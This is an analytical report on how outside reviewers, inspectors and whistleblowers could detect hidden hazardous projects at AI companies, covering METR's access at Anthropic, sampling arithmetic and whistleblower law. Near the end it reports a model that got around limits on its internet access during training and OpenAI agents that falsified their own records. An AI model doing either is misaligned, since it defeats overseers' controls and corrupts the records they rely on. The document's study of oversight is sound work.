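Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up, because employee-level access brings as much material as an employee receives. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both views seem reasonable, because a team of six could be too small to search the company but large enough to follow good leads.

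The earlier example of a company with 20,000 experiments a quarter, 20 of them hazardous, gives a rough idea of the difference. Six reviewers working 60 days each have 360 working days. If they need half a day per experiment, they can examine 720, or 3.6 percent of the total. If they recognise half of the hazardous ones they see, their chance of finding any is:

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.036)^20 ≈ 30 percent

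With the automatic screen from that example, the six reviewers would have 418 flagged experiments to examine, which would take 209 working days. They would probably find about nine of the hazardous ones and have 151 days left for other work. Hiring more reviewers would help, but giving the existing six a reliable way to choose what to read would help more. The screen would have to run on records that the company could not secretly alter, and a company that knew how the screen worked could still try to evade it.

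METR will presumably have AI agents do much of the reading at Anthropic, as it did with the Hugging Face transcripts, even though the agents are unreliable. If the agents run on models made by the company under review, METR will be relying partly on the company's own models to judge it. Checking a sample of the agents' conclusions by hand, or repeating the analysis with another developer's model, would reduce that problem.

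A larger team would not be enough if the company decided where it could look. In most of METR's work so far, companies have controlled the scope, for example by setting the dates of the Hugging Face investigation or excluding topics from interviews. Companies have legitimate reasons for some limits, including the risk that attackers steal their secrets from the evaluator. Attackers targeted METR twice in 2026, first stealing a key that gave access to public models and later probing its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held several developers' secrets would be an even more attractive target. Letting reviewers read sensitive records only on the company's premises is a better response to this risk than withholding the records.

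### Few settled claims to audit

Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against detailed rules about what counts as income, but reviewers of AI companies have no comparable agreed rules for deciding whether a model's risk is "low" or how much AI has accelerated research. In the November assessment, the estimate of acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the wider debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

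The lack of agreed rules is a strong reason not to treat a reviewer's overall judgement as a certificate of safety. It is a weaker objection to reviews in general, because reviewers can settle many of the claims companies make. METR established that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer and had expressed less certainty in its private risk report than in its public one. METR could also date internal models by when most employees gained access to them. A reviewer could similarly check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, whether the results reached management, and whether every model in the computing records appears in the risk assessment. These checks don't require agreement about how dangerous a model is, and they are the most likely to expose work that a company failed to report.

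Jurkovic and colleagues raised a deeper problem in October, when they wrote that they were not confident their methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was relatively light and used only Anthropic's internal risk report. But their doubt affects how much anybody can learn from a favourable verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's models are seriously dangerous. A reviewer would report "low risk" 95 percent of the time if they were safe and 70 percent of the time if they were dangerous. After a favourable review, the chance that they are dangerous is:

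(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6 percent

The review lowers the reader's estimate by less than three percentage points. If the reviewer missed only 10 percent of dangerous models, the same verdict would lower the estimate to about 1.2 percent. Reviewers could measure their miss rate by having a company plant harmless imitations of hazardous projects or falsified results without telling them where. Nobody could plant an example of every danger, but a team that missed half of the imitations would have good reason to distrust its clean results.

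The day before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, METR published its own proposals that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would probably do the most to reveal unreported research, because six people can't read everything, and thousands of employees know what they and their colleagues are working on. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. A reviewer working in the building may also hear about a project that no one thought to put in a risk report.

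## What employees can report

Employees can take a concern to a regulator, a member of Congress or a newspaper without waiting for a reviewer to ask. They also usually know what a piece of work is for, which is often unclear from code and chip records. For example, the engineers who chose a model's training examples know whether they wanted it to repair security flaws or exploit them.

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects and expects them, along with intelligence gathering, to be the most effective. One reason is that technical methods can often check only narrow claims about a model, while staff can also tell an inspector whether a company is keeping a loosely worded safety promise, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Whistleblower programmes also need no new technology, and the two researchers thought governments could set them up in under a year.

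Hiding a large project requires many people to keep quiet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the contributors that developers named in their papers: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models. A company that tampered with its chips or monitors to hide a project would need even more accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

A simple formula shows how much the number matters. If N people understand that a project is hazardous, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, then:

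Chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person who knew about the research had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, which is an invented figure, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent with 287 people and about 10 percent with ten. These figures treat each person's decision as independent, but real colleagues share managers, beliefs and often a financial stake in the company. Most contributors to a large model see only their own part of it, so the number who know enough to report may be far smaller than the number of names listed.

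### Who may report what

The law protects some of these people from retaliation, depending on their job and on what they report.

| Rule | Who is covered | What they may report | Is a lawful but hazardous project covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general labour law | All employees | Suspected violations of law, including of SB 53 | No |
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Yes, if the danger meets the law's definition |
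| EU AI Office's reporting tool | People with a professional connection to an AI provider, including contractors and shareholders | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Yes, if the company has not responded appropriately |

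SB 53's main advance is that some employees can report a danger even when nobody has broken the law, but it is unclear which employees qualify. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who handle catastrophic risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition quite narrow. The definition excludes contractors, whom companies often hire to test models for dangers, and the staff of outside evaluators.

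An engineer on the security team from the earlier example might fear that criminals could use the team's model to break into hospitals. The engineer would have no clear protection for reporting that danger, because building the model is legal and SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a person directs falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. But if the company's published safety framework promised a test for attack skills and the team skipped it, any employee could report that as a violation. Employees therefore have less that they can safely report if their company's framework makes fewer promises.

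Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must give the person who reported monthly updates and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries, so directors might learn of a project before any regulator does. But LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid them to try.

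The state may not act on a report, because according to LawAI the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger is lawful. The fine for retaliating against an employee who reports is at most $10,000, though a dismissed employee can also sue for damages, which a company would take more seriously.

The European Commission opened its AI Act whistleblower tool in November 2025. Insiders can use it anonymously and in any official EU language (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported at the time that legal protection for its users would not begin until August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could perhaps use the tool, but EU law would probably be little help if their employer then fired them.

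The broadest protection is still a proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would cover reports to Congress and would not require a minimum number of deaths for a report to qualify. No employment contract could waive its protections, and a worker who won a case would get their job back and twice their lost pay. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

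Other federal proposals could change the protections California's employees have now. A draft that Representatives Trahan and Obernolte released in June included whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Their later bill on frontier models would bring the state frontier laws under federal control. In September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) quotes him on the slow process. Anthropic's draft bill would also require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

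### The exit agreements and what followed

Until 2024, contracts were a major obstacle to employees speaking out. In May of that year, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman said that the provision embarrassed him and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit papers. Weeks later, 13 current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public letter, which Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* describes. They asked companies to stop using such agreements, tolerate open criticism, support anonymous reporting and refrain from retaliation.

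In July 2024, insiders also raised concerns that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop them from doing so, and published its whistleblowing policy in October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found the policy short on specific guarantees and objected that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. When the article appeared in December 2025, Anthropic was about to publish its own policy.

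SB 53 has since addressed part of this dispute. Its labour provisions (text on FindLaw) forbid contracts that stop covered employees from reporting these dangers to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. They do not explicitly protect employees who go to the public, even in an emergency.

Some employees have made their concerns public. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that the world was in peril (Scripps News, *AI safety shake-up*). In September another Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade, which put pressure on Congress, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These warnings may be important, but they gave an inspector few leads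 because they were mostly about where the companies were heading rather than particular projects.

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, was more specific when he resigned from OpenAI in October. In an essay for The Atlantic, he described a model that got around limits on its internet access during training. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not stop the model automatically, as it should have. An inspector could ask for the records of that alert. Robinson's larger complaint was about culture, and in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws.

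The same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers after accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI named neither the organisation nor the information, so outsiders can't judge who is right. But SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include private safety groups, so the law might not have helped the researchers even if the information had concerned a serious danger. At Anthropic, by contrast, staff are allowed to talk to METR because the company invited it in.

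What OpenAI employees told Reuters about the German wiki is probably the most useful disclosure for detection so far, because it concerned a specific incident that outsiders had already partly uncovered. These cases don't show how many employees have stayed silent, and neither does Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, which was about automation.

### What a reward would be worth

An employee who reports a project may be risking a fortune in shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, deals with a similar problem by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects with their help. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the awards for 2023 alone at $600 million. At the highest rate, the penalties behind those awards would come to:

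$600 million ÷ 0.30 = $2 billion

At the lowest rate, they would come to $6 billion. The programme therefore seems to bring in far more than it costs, although the SEC might have found some of the violations without help.

The SEC's rewards of 10% to 30% would work badly under California's AI law, SB 53. A whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 from the maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is little compensation for someone who stands to lose several million dollars in shares. If the EU shared its fines on the SEC's terms, a whistleblower would receive $60 million to $180 million from the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill currently offers a reward.

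Employees promised a share of the fine also get nothing for reporting a project that is hazardous but lawful, because there is no fine. A regulator could instead pay a fixed sum for information that leads it to a dangerous capability the company had not reported. Either kind of reward might tempt people to invent accusations, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when other evidence confirms the accusation.

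### Visits that single nobody out

Money helps employees report only if they can reach an inspector safely. A company, or a government behind it, might monitor its researchers' phones and computers, and encryption offers little protection if somebody has tampered with the device or pointed a camera at the screen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that employees and inspectors meet in person, in a building that the inspectors secure themselves near the company's offices.

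The proposal requires the company to send its relevant employees to the inspectors regularly, for visits of equal length, so that the company can't tell from a visit whether someone reported a hidden project. If only people with something to report went, the company could identify them by watching who visited. At very large suppliers, which may have 100,000 staff, the inspectors would mainly see the people closest to the work.

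During a visit, the employee could read the company's declaration about their own project on a computer. Representatives of both sides would guard the computer but could not see the screen. The inspector would take only a digital fingerprint of the declaration, to check that the company has submitted the same version elsewhere. Even an engineer who knows of no violation might notice that the declaration describes a two-month project when the team has worked on it for six months.

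The company also needs protection, because an inspector could use a private conversation to steal secrets. Both sides would agree on the questions in advance, and employees would not be allowed to hand over models, data or code. They could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for more. The company might send impostors or leave out employees whose answers could be awkward for it, so inspectors would check the people it sends against published papers and social media, and test whether they know what their jobs require. An impostor could also reveal the deception.

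Routine interviews can catch employees who are hiding something, since a group that has agreed on a lie may struggle to keep the details consistent. Chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to interview staff at the plants they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but if that government were running the secret project, the researcher would be unlikely to speak freely in front of it. For a domestic regulator, private interviews on neutral ground would be simpler and probably better.

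The visits conceal who talked only until inspectors act on what they were told. If six people knew about a project and inspectors demand its files the next morning, the company can narrow the source to those six. Inspectors could wait, or request the files as part of a larger routine sample, but a delay would be hard to justify if the danger were urgent.

### Partial knowledge and fewer witnesses

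A company that wants to hide a project can choose a small, loyal team and tell other employees as little as possible. Those employees may still notice missing chips or odd purchases, but they could easily misread what they see. Someone who finds a folder of working attacks might, in good faith, report a weapons project when the team is building a defence. Even a correct report may cover only a small part of the project.

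A partial tip can still help inspectors. In the earlier example, they had time to examine 25 of a company's 1,000 projects, which gave them a 2.5 percent chance of finding the single hazardous one. If a tip correctly identifies its department, and that department has 50 projects, examining 25 of them raises the chance to 50 percent. A tip that identifies the wrong department wastes the inspectors' time, and staff cannot report a capability that nobody has noticed yet.

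Automation may weaken testimony more than secrecy does. If AI systems did most of the work and only ten people understood a project, each of them would have to be about 25 times as likely to report it as each person in a group of 287 for the chance of detection to be the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that some people will remain as managers, overseers of AI systems and data centre workers. But data centre workers may not know what an experiment is for, and managers usually have the most to lose by reporting it.

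The same study suggests requiring developers to train AI models that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Such a model might raise false alarms about legitimate safety research, and OpenAI's agents have falsified their own records, so nobody should rely on it alone. A company could also remove the training, but inspectors could interview whoever ordered the change and anyone who carried it out.
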